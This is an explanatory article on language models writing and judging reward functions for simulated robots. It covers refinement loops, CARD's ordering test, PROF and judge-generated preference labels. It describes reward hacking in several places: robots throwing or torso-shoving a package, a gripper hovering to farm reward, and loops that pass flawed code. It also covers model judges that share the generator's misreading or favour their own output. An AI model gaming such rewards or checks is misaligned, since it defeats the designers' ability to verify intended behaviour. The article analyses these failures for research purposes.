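# Using a language model to judge agent behaviour when refining reward functions, and the risk of circular evaluation

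## Reward functions, intended behaviour and the refinement loop

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent, such as a robot's controller, acts in an environment (usually a physics simulator) and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent to maximise its total reward over time. A reward function calculates the reward, and in simulated robotics it is usually a short piece of code written for the task. If the code rewards the wrong behaviour, the agent learns that behaviour, and often becomes good at it.

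Since 2023, several research groups have had large language models write this code. The model reads a description of the task and writes a reward function, a simulator trains an agent on it, and the model revises the code based on the result. In the earlier systems, people judged the result, either by watching the agent or by writing a test in advance. Some newer systems instead use a second call to a language model to score a record of the agent's behaviour against the task description. This is much cheaper than paying people to watch the agent, but a model that misread the task when writing the reward may misread it again when judging the outcome.

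### A package, a mark and two hands

Suppose a designer tells a humanoid robot to push a package to a mark on the floor while keeping both hands on it. This is a simplified version of a task for a simulated humanoid in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026). Suppose also that the reward function depends only on the package's position, returning at each step minus the distance in metres between the package and the mark.

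The agent chooses its actions by a rule called the policy, in practice a neural network that turns the robot's sensor readings into motor commands. One run of the task is an episode, and the record of an episode (states, actions and outcome) is a trajectory. A trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards. Textbook definitions multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The arithmetic here omits this discount.

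Suppose the package starts four metres from the mark and an episode lasts ten steps. A robot that pushes properly, with both hands, moves the package half a metre per step and reaches the mark on the eighth. The distances after each step are 3.5, 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and then three zeros, so the return is −14. A robot that leans on the package with its chest and shoves it at the same speed also gets −14. A third robot spends two steps picking the package up, then throws it, and the package is on the mark by the fourth step. Its distances are 4, 4, 2 and then zeros, so its return is −10.

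The throw earns the highest reward, so training will favour it over the push if training ever finds it. The reward also does not distinguish using the hands from using the chest. A success flag is a yes-or-no signal that the simulator computes from a condition a person wrote. It would not help if the condition were "package within tolerance of the mark at the end", because all three robots would pass. In practice, Lee and colleagues saw humanoids kick the package, throw it or shove it with the torso, and the benchmark counted these as successes.

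### From intent to behaviour

Four steps separate what a designer wants from what the robot does, and each has its own way of going wrong.

The designer starts with an intent, which includes everything they want from the robot, whether or not they ever write it down. Putting it into words gives the stated objective, and the typical error is to leave something out. Someone who wants a package pushed presumably also wants it undamaged, but may not think to say so. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot that must open a cabinet. The instruction doesn't specify whether to pull the handle or the edge of the door, and pulling the edge is more likely to damage both the furniture and the robot. They also told a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, to lie down, without saying which way up. Someone had to look at the trained Ant to see that it lay with its torso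 the wrong way round, and a one-sentence correction ("top down, not bottom up") then fixed it.

The next step is to translate the stated objective into reward code, and the error here is code that doesn't match the objective. The mismatch can be obvious, as in the package example, where the code omits the hands altogether. It can also be subtler. One reward function in Lee and colleagues' experiments included every requirement but weighted them wrongly. The reward for moving the package forward overshadowed the term for hand contact, and the robot pushed with its torso and forearms. People don't reliably write good rewards either. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners in which 92% reported designing rewards by manual trial and error and 89% considered their own rewards sub-optimal.

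Training then turns the reward function into a policy, and this step can fail even when the code is right. The robot may never happen to try the rewarded behaviour, or one part of the reward may stop it from exploring the behaviour that another part rewards. In a basketball task studied by Lee and colleagues, the reward for catching the ball kept the robot from learning to throw it. Results can also vary a good deal with the random seed. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, retrained agents on the simulator's stock reward for opening a cabinet, changing only the seed. The average share of steps with the drawer open was 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.35. Someone who saw only one of those runs could easily have judged the reward function to be better or worse than it was.

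The final step is from the policy to its observed behaviour, where the error is an unrepresentative sample. A policy that pushes the package well from directly behind may kick it when the episode starts from the side, and a few recordings may miss this. Cardenoso and Caarls ran each final policy in 128 simulated copies with randomised starting conditions, while Lee and colleagues' main measure of how well a policy follows its instruction uses five videos per policy.

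Lee and colleagues write the whole problem as one formula. Given an instruction I, an environment E, a training procedure L and a scoring function S, find the reward function

R* ∈ arg max over R of S( L(E, R), I ).

L(E, R) is the policy produced by training on R. S compares that policy's behaviour with the instruction, and the best reward function is the one whose policy scores highest. The formula contains the stated objective, I, but not the intent behind it, so a search that solves it perfectly can still produce an Ant on its back. It also takes S as given, so the search relies on S's scores even where they are wrong.

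### The refinement loop

Few people would expect a model to write a good reward function at the first attempt, so the systems in this literature work in rounds. The details differ, but most follow this outline:

1. A designer writes the stated objective and gives it to a language model, the generator, along with a description of the environment: which quantities the simulator exposes and what the code may call.
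2. The generator writes one or more candidate reward functions. An automatic check throws out or repairs code that does not run.
3. The simulator trains a policy on each candidate.
4. Each policy runs for a number of episodes, and the system records the trajectories.
5. **Someone or something says how good the behaviour is.** This is the only step that compares what the robot did with what it ought to have done.
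6. The system keeps the best candidate and passes it back to the generator with an account of what went wrong. The generator revises the code, and the loop returns to step 2 until it has used up its rounds.

Some systems rearrange these steps. For instance, *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds an ordering test that can reject revised code before step 3, avoiding a training run. Most of the remaining steps need no judgement about the task, since code either runs or crashes and a return is a sum. Step 5 is different because the simulator contains the answer only if a person has put it there.

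It is also slow to do by hand. Ma and colleagues' system, Eureka, samples 16 candidates in each of 5 rounds and repeats the search 5 times per task, for up to 400 reward functions. At five clips each, a person would have to watch up to 2,000 clips per task.

### What people still had to supply

Before language models wrote reward code, the best-known way to handle a task that nobody could put into a formula was to ask people to compare behaviours. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a neural network that assigns a reward to every step, on the assumption that the chance of a person preferring clip A over clip B is

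P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / ( exp(R_A) + exp(R_B) ),

where R_A and R_B are the summed rewards of the two clips. Equal sums give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Fitting means adjusting the network until these probabilities match the answers people gave. Meanwhile the agent trains on the network's current output, and new clips go out for comparison.

The method needed surprisingly little human labour. With about 700 comparisons, it came close to matching training on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. With 900, which took less than an hour to collect, it taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Atari games took 5,500. But when Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys. The early clips didn't show this behaviour,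 so people had no chance to mark it down. People therefore had to keep comparing clips for as long as the agent kept developing new behaviours, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to collect one batch of labels and reuse it.

Text2Reward had a language model, GPT-4, write the reward code but kept people for step 5. After each training cycle, a user watches videos of the robot and describes what is wrong in ordinary language, and the model rewrites the code. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the generated code did about as well as expert-written rewards or better, before anyone had commented on it. Comments helped when the first attempt failed or the instruction was ambiguous. On a task of stacking one cube on another, they raised the success rate in one setting from 0% to 100%. A comment gives much more information than a preference between two clips because it can name the fault. However,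 a person still has to watch every round, and in these experiments that person was one of the researchers, who saw only the videos and the learning curve, not the code.

Eureka removed the person from the refinement rounds. It generates many candidate reward functions, trains with each one and selects the best using a task metric, F, which the designer supplies in advance. For the 20 two-handed manipulation tasks in its test suite, F was a success flag; for the other 9, it varied with the task. The generator receives the values of F and each reward component, recorded at intervals during training, and uses them to revise the reward function. Ma and colleagues report that the resulting rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of the 29 tasks.

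That figure needs careful interpretation because F was used both to choose the reward functions and to measure the final results. It shows that Eureka is good at raising F, but F may not capture what people want, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. They tested this with two versions of a running humanoid, one from the ordinary search and one for which a person described in words how the gait should change. Twenty people outside the project compared videos of the two, and a large majority preferred the second, even though it ran somewhat slower.

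Sun and colleagues list Eureka among the methods that need no human feedback, but this is true only of the rounds themselves, because somebody wrote human judgement into F before the search began. Cardenoso and Caarls make the same objection, that Eureka can refine a reward function but cannot define what good performance is. In the package example, the natural F is whether the package reaches the mark, and the throw satisfies it from the start. The reward components would not help much either, since their values may not distinguish a thrown package from a pushed one. A designer could improve F by including hand contact, but a designer who can write a complete test of the right behaviour has already done much of the work that the generator was supposed to take over.

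### A model at step 5

A model judge is meant to fill this gap. The judge is a language model, or a vision-language model that can also take in images and video. It receives the stated objective and one or more trajectories, then assesses whether the behaviour does what the objective asks and, if not, where it falls short, as people did for Text2Reward. Such a judge can distinguish a throw from a push, which F could not, without anyone having to watch 2,000 clips.

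The judge may not be independent of the reward it evaluates. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5 both to write the reward code and to judge the videos during refinement. For the final alignment scores they switched to GPT-4.1, a different model from the same company, working from the same instruction. Cardenoso and Caarls have a model derive the metric from the task description and write it as code. In their main experiments, one small model, GPT-4.1 nano, wrote both the metric and the rewards, though they also checked the final policies against metrics they had written by hand. In *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (2025), the prompt that asks a model to criticise a video of a simulated body also lists the reward terms used in training and their weights. A judge given that list may end up checking whether the body did what the reward encouraged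 rather than what was intended.

The verdicts may still be right, because the judge sees what the robot did, which the generator could not see when it first wrote the code. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 caught the torso-pushing in a policy trained on its own reward code. But suppose the generator takes "keeping both hands on it" to mean keeping both hands close to the package, and rewards closeness. The robot learns to shove the package with its chest while its hands hover beside it. If the judge interprets the phrase the same way, it gives the hovering hands full marks, and no other step in the loop compares the behaviour with what the designer wanted.

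## Testing reward code against ranked trajectories

Training is the slow part of the refinement loop, and a lot of bad reward code can be caught without it. If the simulator has already recorded some episodes in which the robot finished the task and some in which it didn't, a short program can run new reward code over those recordings and calculate the reward each episode would have earned. If the failures earn more than the successes, the code probably has a fault.

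Sun and colleagues built this check into their 2024 system, CARD, and named it trajectory preference evaluation (TPE). TPE does not use a model as a judge. A refinement loop can also use a language model to rank the trajectories, but the comparison that follows is the same and has most of the same weaknesses.

### The order-preserving condition

CARD has a Coder, which writes and verifies the reward code, and an Evaluator, which prepares the feedback that the Coder receives between revisions. For this test the Evaluator, which is not a language model, only compares numbers. The simulator's success flags alone determine which trajectories count as good, so the loop still depends on a person's definition of success.

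The test works like this:

1. The simulator trains a policy on an early version of the reward code, and the system stores trajectories from that run, each with its success flag.
2. The Coder revises the code.
3. The Evaluator runs the revised code over every stored trajectory to find the reward the robot would have received at each step.
4. It reduces each trajectory to one number, the average discounted return per step.
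5. It compares the successes with the failures. If the successes score high enough, the revised code goes on to training. If they don't, the Coder gets a report of the mismatch, called preference feedback, and revises the code again without a training run in between.

For a trajectory τ with T steps and rewards r_0, r_1 and so on, the number in step 4 is

G(τ) = (1/T) × Σ γ^t r_t,

where γ is the discount factor. A reward function is order-preserving if

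min G(τ) over the successes > max G(τ) over the failures.

The condition requires the lowest-scoring success to score above the highest-scoring failure. Dividing by T keeps episodes from scoring higher merely because they are long. A robot that unlocks a door quickly may end its episode after 50 steps, while one that never unlocks it continues until time runs out, collecting small rewards throughout.

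The test requires recordings that contain every quantity the reward code might read. If a revision uses the force on the left hand and nobody logged it, the Evaluator can't recompute the reward. The store must also contain at least one success. If no policy has ever completed the task, the condition has no success to rank above the failures. Designers most need help with the reward on such tasks.

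### What the 0.8 threshold counts

The strict condition is hard to meet because a failure that stops one centimetre short of the target should receive nearly as much reward as a success, and a clumsy success can easily receive less than that failure. In practice CARD relaxes the condition and uses a threshold of 0.8, which is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a share of.

A reward function might give three successes average scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.55, and two failures average scores of 0.6 and 0.4. The worst success (0.55) scores below the best failure (0.6), so the strict condition fails. The success scores higher in five of the six possible success-failure pairs, or 83%. But only two of the three successes (67%) beat every failure, and only one of the two failures (50%) scores below every success. With a threshold of 0.8, the code passes if the program counts pairs but fails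 if it counts successes or failures.

The choice matters more when more trajectories are stored. Suppose the store holds 100 successes and 100 failures, ranked correctly except that one failure scores highest.

| What the program counts | Five trajectories | 200 trajectories, one failure on top |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 5 of 6 (83%) | 9,900 of 10,000 (99%) |
| Successes above every failure | 2 of 3 (67%) | 0 of 100 (0%) |
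| Failures below every success | 1 of 2 (50%) | 99 of 100 (99%) |

That one failure might be a glitch in the success flag, in which case 99% is a fair score, or the robot might have found a way to collect reward without doing the task. Training pushes the robot towards the behaviour with the highest return, so a single failure at the top of the ranking can matter more than the 9,900 correctly ordered pairs. Anyone rebuilding this test should settle the count before copying the threshold, and should examine the highest-scoring failure regardless of the count.

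### When a pass still leads to the wrong behaviour

The average per step is a convenient number for comparing recordings, but training maximises the total. These can disagree badly.

Suppose the reward function for unlocking a door mostly rewards keeping the gripper near the lock. One robot unlocks the door in 50 steps, which ends the episode, and averages 0.6 per step. Another hovers beside the lock for 200 steps without turning it and averages 0.55. Because the successful robot has the higher average, the code is order-preserving and passes even the strict test. But the successful robot's total reward is 50 × 0.6 = 30, while the hovering robot's is 200 × 0.55 = 110, so an agent trained to maximize total reward learns to hover.

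The example depends on the episode ending at success. If the robot could stay at the unlocked door and keep collecting 0.6 per step until step 200, it would total 120, more than it would get by hovering.

The result also depends on the discount factor γ, which the sums above leave out. With γ = 0.99 and steady rewards, the successful trajectory scores about 23.7 and the hovering one about 47.6, so hovering still scores higher. Finishing the task scores higher only when γ is below roughly 0.95, because later steps then count for much less. The same reward code can therefore be safe or unsafe depending on a training setting that isn't in the code.

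Discounting also biases the test against long trajectories, because it shrinks later rewards while the division by T counts every step equally. For example, suppose a reward function gives a reward of 1 at every step, whatever the robot does. With γ = 0.99, a 50-step success gets G = 0.79 and a 200-step failure gets G = 0.43. If the successes in the store are all shorter than the failures, this function satisfies the strict condition without containing any information about the task. Training on it would teach the robot to make its episodes as long as possible by never finishing the task.

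A fairly easy fix is to compare the totals as well. Totals favour long episodes, which is the usual objection to using them, but training has the same bias, and the test is meant to predict what training will do. In the hovering case the totals are 110 and 30, so the code fails the test.

The other obvious repair is to add a bonus for success. A bonus of 5 on the last step raises the successful robot's average reward from 0.6 to 0.7, so the code passes the ordering test comfortably, but the robot's total is still only 35. The bonus would have to exceed 80 for that total to beat the total for hovering. The test doesn't require a bonus that large, so a generator that adjusts its code until the test passes could stop well short of it.

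Separating success from failure more sharply doesn't always improve training. In an experiment in *PGPO* (2026) on ALFWorld, a collection of household tasks, giving failed episodes a final reward of −10 instead of 0 was not enough to make training effective. The training method used there rescales returns within groups of similar states, which probably cancels part of the change, so the result may not carry over to robot simulators.

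### Behaviour that nobody has recorded yet

Stored trajectories show only what earlier policies did. A new reward function may lead the agent to behave in ways those trajectories don't include, such as using an exploit that no policy has discovered yet.

In the package task, the reward depends only on distance. Suppose the store holds the two-handed push, which earned −14 over ten steps, and a robot that stood still and earned −40. The averages per step are −1.4 and −4, so the reward function ranks them correctly and passes the test. During training, a robot then throws the package and earns −10, more than the push. The test could not have caught this because the store contained no throws. Christiano and colleagues had much the same problem when they collected all their human comparisons at the start of training.

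CARD's kind of test can improve over time if the system adds the trajectories from each training run to the store, because a newly discovered trick then becomes part of the next test. Programmers do something similar with regression tests. When they fix a bug, they add a test that should catch it if it returns. But this only works if the success flag marks the trick as a failure. The natural flag for the package task counts the throw as a success, so the system stores it as one, and the next revision of the reward code has to rank it above the failures.

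Success flags also can't rank two successes, so the order-preserving condition doesn't constrain how the push and the throw compare. Lee and colleagues similarly argue that earlier automated reward design relies on coarse signals, such as success rate, that carry little information about what the behaviour means.

The test can also reject a better reward function. Suppose the generator writes a good one for the package task, with a term for keeping both hands on the package. Under this code the throw averages 0.2, and a careful two-handed push that stops a little outside the tolerance averages 0.6. A designer would probably be pleased with these scores, since the careful push is much closer to the intent. But the throw is flagged as a success and the careful push as a failure, so the better code violates the condition. If the store contains enough throws, the test rejects the code even at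 0.8. The preference feedback then indicates that the throw should have scored higher, and the generator's next revision may well undo the improvement.

A wrong flag therefore does more damage in the ordering test, where it influences how the reward code is revised, than in a final report, where it inflates the success rate of a finished policy.

### What CARD achieved

Sun and colleagues tested CARD on 12 tasks from Meta-World and ManiSkill2, two collections of simulated robot manipulation tasks, with five random seeds. On 10 of the 12, policies trained on its rewards did about as well as or better than those trained on expert-written rewards. CARD used about 14,200 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), while Eureka used about 663,000, or about 47 times as many.

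The ordering test doesn't save tokens. Each time a piece of code fails, the test avoids a training run but uses extra tokens, because the Coder has to read the feedback and write another version. The difference in tokens more likely arises because Eureka samples many candidates in every round. To judge TPE's benefit, we would need to compare the number of training runs it avoided with the number of good reward functions it wrongly sent back.

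There is less direct evidence for the ordering test than for the headline results. The Coder also receives feedback about the training process and about individual trajectories. Sun and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each one adds, but it covered only three tasks. That is limited evidence of how much the ordering test contributes on the other nine, and even more limited for tasks with less reliable success flags.

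The mechanism appears in one case, the Meta-World task Door Unlock, where the Coder responded to preference feedback by adding a success bonus to the reward function. This is a sensible correction that a human engineer might also make. It is also the most direct way to make successful trajectories score higher than failed ones in the test, so a designer who sees such a bonus should repeat the calculation from the hovering example to check that the bonus is large enough to affect the totals.

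More rounds did not keep improving results, and Sun and colleagues reported declines after a third revision. If the loop only checks whether stored successes outrank stored failures, it stops producing useful feedback fairly soon. Once the code passes, the ranking doesn't show what to change next, and further changes can break something that the recordings don't test.

### A version with no training runs at all

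A year later, some of the same researchers relied much more on the idea. *PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) addresses offline learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset of trajectories and never acts in the simulator. Since it isn't possible to train a policy, observe its behaviour and try again, the reward function has to be chosen by an ordering test alone.

PROF needs one expert trajectory and relies on two assumptions: the expert should earn at least as much as any trajectory in the dataset, and more than copies of itself with random noise added. The system makes 10,000 noisy copies by disturbing the recorded observations and actions slightly. It leaves the last step of each copy alone, because noise there could turn a success into a failure or the reverse. It then calculates a dominance score for each candidate reward function:

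S = ½ × (share of dataset trajectories with return ≤ λ + share of noisy copies with return < λ).

Here λ is the expert's return plus a tolerance of 1%. The score counts the trajectories that fall below the expert, much like the last row of the table above, but it uses total return where CARD uses an average. A language model compares the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring code, explains why one is better and writes new versions. After one or two rounds, the best-scoring code labels the whole dataset with rewards, and training begins.

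On nine datasets of simulated running and hopping, agents trained on these rewards reached a combined score of 724.8, compared with 692.4 for the same learning algorithm on the original, human-written rewards. On six maze tasks, the totals were 409.4 and 378.0 respectively. On one hopping dataset, the method scored 65.9, less than the 80.9 scored by a simpler method that rewards closeness to the expert's recorded steps.

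These are good results for a procedure that never runs a policy before the final training, but the procedure still relied on human judgement. Sun and colleagues chose the expert trajectory by its return, taking the highest under the dataset's original reward, and the final scores measure performance on that same task. In the prompt for the running task, they also told the model that the environment rewards forward movement and penalises backward movement. The generator therefore had a clear description to turn into code and a near-ideal example to check the code against. Someone with a new task and a vague idea of good behaviour would have to supply both.

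The dominance score is also flawed, because it can be perfect for a useless reward function. Suppose every trajectory lasts 1,000 steps and the reward function gives 1 at each step, whatever the agent does. The expert's return is 1,000, so λ is 1,010. Every trajectory in the dataset and every noisy copy also returns 1,000, which is below λ, so both shares are 100% and the function gets the maximum score of 1. CARD's strict condition would reject this function, because successes and failures of equal length tie. A language model is unlikely to write a constant reward when the prompt asks it to make a robot run. But because of the tolerance, a function that barely distinguishes good behaviour from bad can score as highly as one that distinguishes them well.

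The noisy copies are also unlikely to reveal undiscovered exploits. The noise is 5% of the normal variation in the expert's movements, so the copies behave much like the expert. An exploit is usually a different way of behaving that earns a high reward, and small random errors around a good trajectory seldom produce one.

PROF also shows the decline with extra rounds, and its results are easier to interpret. Performance was best after one round of revision for running and hopping, and after two for the mazes, then fell. PROF keeps every reward function it has written and uses the one with the highest dominance score, so the winning score could not fall even as the agents got worse. Sun and colleagues attribute the decline to limited information and the risk of reward hacking, meaning behaviour that collects reward without doing the task. They ran the whole search only once per setting, so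 luck may account for some of the decline.

### Checking similarity, and checking one known failure

Some methods screen reward code without testing how it ranks trajectories. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) has a language model write several versions of each part of a reward function, then measures how similar the versions are in text and in meaning. The uncertainty of a part is 1 minus the higher of the two similarities. The model rewrites parts with high uncertainty, and an optimiser then tunes the numerical settings of each part separately.

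With this scoring, the system needed 20% fewer training iterations on average to reach the same performance, and it reached a success rate of about 66% on 20 two-handed manipulation tasks, against about 55% for Eureka. But similarity is only evidence that the model is consistent, and it can be consistently wrong. If the generator misinterprets "keeping both hands on it" as "keeping both hands near it" and writes that term five times in almost the same words, the similarity might be 0.95 and the uncertainty 0.05. The method would then leave the faulty term alone and work on others. The calculation doesn't use trajectories, so it couldn't reveal the mistake. Mo does validate the final reward function in simulation, using the usual task metric.

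*CriticHack* (2026) is closer to CARD. It checks whether rewards that a trained model computes from images favour a specific failure, in which the robot handles the wrong object. Before training starts, the check runs the initial policy once, scores every execution with the candidate reward, and flags the reward if the wrong-object executions earn more on average than the executions they compete with.

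Unlike CARD, this check uses recordings from the policy that is about to be trained, so they show the behaviours that training will start from. It needs only 120 to 512 executions, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. In nine studies, the rewards that the check flagged led to more wrong-object executions than the true reward did, and the others did not. Seven of the nine predictions came before the training runs, which makes this better evidence than a rule fitted to existing results.

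The check works partly because the question is narrow. The researchers knew which failure they were worried about and had outcome definitions that could identify it in every execution. They also had to decide which executions to compare it with. For a drawer task, they compared the failure with all other executions, but for stacking, they compared it only with stacks of the right object. A robot that picked up the correct object and then slammed it down would not have counted as a wrong-object failure, however much reward it earned.

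## Getting trajectory labels from a language model

Success flags can't distinguish the two-handed push from the throw, but a language model can if it has the stated objective and a good enough record of each episode. It compares two trajectories and gives a preference label, which marks the first as better, the second as better, or the two as about equal. These labels can replace success flags in the ordering test. The program then counts how often the reward code gives the higher total to the trajectory labelled better, so it can also check the order of two successes.

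The labels are often wrong, though. In published tests, agreement with a reference answer mostly ranges from about 50%, which is no better than chance, to about 90%. Agreement depends heavily on the judge's input and on how similar the trajectories are.

### The procedure

The systems differ in detail, but the work usually goes like this:

1. Choose trajectories to compare, ideally from the same starting position. Many systems cut long episodes into short segments.
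2. Turn each one into something the model can take in, such as sentences, lists of numbers, images or video.
3. Write a prompt that gives the stated objective, explains what the numbers or images show and fixes the form of the answer.
4. Ask for a comparison of two trajectories, a ranking of several, or a score for each one.
5. Ask again with the trajectories in the opposite order, because models tend to favour a position, such as whichever comes first.
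6. Allow the answer that two trajectories are about equal, or that the judge can't tell.
7. Combine the answers into one label per pair, and decide what to do with contradictions.

The number of calls to the language model depends on the form of the question. Ranking eight trajectories takes one call, or two if the ranking is repeated with the order reversed. Scoring each trajectory separately takes eight calls, and comparing all 28 pairs in both orders takes 56.

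The prompt can be short. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) wanted a robot arm to press a button. Their prompt gives that goal in one sentence and explains three sets of coordinates, for the gripper, the object it must touch and the target. They then ask the model whether two trajectories differ in achieving the goal and which does better. The model replies 1 or 2 to pick a trajectory, or 0 if it is unsure.

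### What the judge reads

Someone has to decide what goes into the description, and the judge can't consider anything left out. If the description of the package task lists only the package's position, the throw looks like a faster push. Even if the objective mentions hands, the judge has no evidence about them.

*Beyond Human Preferences* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that shows both the appeal of written descriptions and this limit. The agent had to fetch a key and open a door in a grid world. Hand-written rules turned each episode into a sentence or two on whether the agent succeeded, how many steps it took and how often it dropped the key. Mixtral 8×7B and Qwen-max used these descriptions to pick the better of two episodes. Agents trained on a reward fitted to those choices learned the task in about 50,000 steps, less than half of what they needed with the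 game's own reward.

Shen and colleagues then changed the reward by adding one sentence to the prompt, which asked for the agent to drop the key exactly three times. The new agents came close to doing so. This worked because the rules already counted dropped keys. A request to stay away from the walls would have failed until somebody rewrote the rules to record how far the agent was from a wall.

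Later systems passed on more of the raw record. Tu and colleagues supplied coordinates for ten steps at a time. For walking robots, *LAPP*, by Jian, Wei and colleagues, supplied velocity, body height, tilt and foot contacts as numbers rather than video, because models such as GPT-4o were slow, expensive and poor at fine detail in video. That reason may be weaker now, since Lee and colleagues' newer system judges video with GPT-5. A judge still saves the designer work, because recording hand contact is much easier than writing a complete test of good pushing, but the designer has to think of recording it.

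Images remove some of that burden. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed vision-language models two frames from an agent's experience and asked which was closer to the goal. A frame from the middle of the push shows where the hands are, even if nobody logged their position, but a frame of the package at rest on the mark doesn't show how it got there. Chen and colleagues compared single frames because they considered models less reliable with several images or video.

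They also measured how often each model's answers were right, using 100 image pairs for each of ten tasks. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored between 70% and 91%. Several smaller models scored exactly 50% on several tasks, which is ambiguous because a model that always replied "unsure" would also have scored 50%. The scoring counted "unsure" as a vote that the second image was no better, which was the right answer for half of the pairs.

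The best prompt wording varied by model and task. Asking GPT-4.1-nano to describe both images before choosing raised its accuracy from 50% to 81% on sweeping a cube into a hole, but lowered it from 84% to 60% on pushing a ball into a goal. With 100 pairs, a difference of a few points could be chance, but differences this large probably aren't. A prompt that worked in another paper needs to be tested again on the new task.

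### Asking twice

In work first released in late 2024, Tu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared its labels with those of a program that always picks the trajectory with the higher hand-written reward. On the button task, the two agreed 58.2% of the time when GPT-4o-mini was asked about each pair once. Agreement rose to 64.8% when they asked about each pair in both orders and discarded pairs with conflicting answers.

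Many of the errors came from pairs in which both trajectories failed. Early in training, the arm might drift upwards in one trajectory and back and to the left in the other, without getting near the button in either. A person would also struggle to choose between them. Tu and colleagues call this query ambiguity. They considered labelling the contradictory pairs as ties, but found that this made the fitted reward worse, so they discarded those pairs.

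Their other remedy was to have the model invent a trajectory better than both in the pair. They added it to the training data as the winner without checking whether it was physically possible. Accuracy on real pairs then reached 72.3%, probably because the robot improved and its trajectories became easier to tell apart. On average, the invented trajectories scored about as high as the better real ones, or higher, on the hand-written reward. Even so, always labelling the model's own trajectory the winner has the same effect as self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output.

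The double check discards pairs for which the judge's answer changes with the order, so it misses mistakes that the judge makes in both orders. With only this check removed, 63% of the system's labels on the button task were right. If errors in the two orders were independent, both answers would be right for 40% of pairs and both wrong for 14%. The system would discard the other 47%, and 74% of the labels it kept would be right. In the experiment, it discarded 37%, and 72% of the labels it kept were right, so both answers were wrong for about 18% of pairs. The comparison is rough because the two versions of the system trained different robots, but it suggests that the judge repeated some of its mistakes.

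### Several judges at once

Another system from 2024, *PrefCLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), uses more models to try to reduce errors. Up to 20 copies of GPT-4, or a mixture of different models, each write a scoring function, which is a short program that takes a whole trajectory and returns a number. These programs then judge every pair of trajectories, so no language model has to read them during training.

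To combine the scores, Wang and colleagues used Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for merging evidence that leaves room for indecision. Suppose one function gives the throw 6 and the push 4. These become shares of 0.6 and 0.4. The method sets aside some of the function's belief as undecided:

undecided = 0.3 × (1 − |0.6 − 0.4|) = 0.24.

It splits the remaining 0.76 in the same proportions, giving 0.456 to the throw and 0.304 to the push. To merge two functions, it multiplies their beliefs, removes the contradictory combinations and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

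This can overturn a majority. If two functions give the throw 52% and the push 48%, and a third gives the push 90%, a vote picks the throw, but the merged belief is 84% for the push. In Wang and colleagues' tests on two tasks, merging worked better than voting. Using 10 copies instead of 3 helped, but 20 were hardly better than 10. On the hardest tasks, it also helped to keep only the functions that agreed well enough with an expert's choices on 15 pairs.

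The method relies on two doubtful assumptions. It treats a wide gap between scores as confidence, although the gap may only reflect the scale on which a person or model wrote the function. It also treats the functions as independent evidence. If ten functions each favour the throw by 60 to 40, the merged belief in the throw is 92%. That would be reasonable if each function scored the throw higher for a separate reason. But if all ten reward a quick arrival and none checks the hands, the method counts the same omission ten times. These judges are also effectively reward functions, since a language model wrote them as code from a description of the task.

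### Fitting a reward to the labels

A system can use the labels to test reward code, or it can fit a neural network to them and use the network as the reward. The fitting usually uses the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Christiano and colleagues fitted this model to human choices. In it, the probability that trajectory A is preferred to trajectory B is P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / ( exp(R_A) + exp(R_B) ), where R_A and R_B are the network's total rewards for the two trajectories.

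Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

L = −[ y log P(A over B) + (1 − y) log P(B over A) ],

summed over all labelled pairs. Here y is 1 if the judge preferred A, 0 if it preferred B and ½ for a tie. Suppose the network currently gives A a total of 2 and B a total of 1, so that P(A over B) is 0.73. A label for A costs 0.31 and a label for B costs 1.31. A tie costs 0.81, and training can lower that only by bringing the two totals closer together.

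A wrong label becomes very expensive when the network is confident. If A leads by six points, a single mistaken label for B costs 6.0, and training may distort the reward to accommodate it. Jian and colleagues limited this by assuming that the judge answers at random 15% of the time, which changes the probability to

P′ = 0.85 × P + 0.15 × 0.5.

The mistaken label now adds about 2.6 to the loss, however far ahead A gets. A random answer is right half the time, so the formula's error rate is only 7.5%. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, about 30% of labels were wrong, though with a different model and different robots. Anyone copying the correction should measure the error rate first.

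Jian and colleagues also allowed a fourth answer, "incomparable", but encouraged the model to use it and "equal" sparingly. Their prompt asked the model to adapt its criteria to the stage of training, so that standing up counts for a lot early on and the rhythm of the gait matters later. This gives the judge a basis for comparison when every robot is failing. However, early and late labels could then follow different standards, and a single reward function would have to be fitted to both.

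Some preferences can't be expressed as a reward for single states. Chen and colleagues built a small world in which the agent must move clockwise around a ring. Every position is both ahead of and behind every other, so no score for a position can express "keep going clockwise". They fitted a second network that compares the current frame with one from 16 steps earlier. The agent is rewarded for progress only if the network ranks the current frame higher whichever order the two frames are given in. Removing this two-way check made the agents perform worse.

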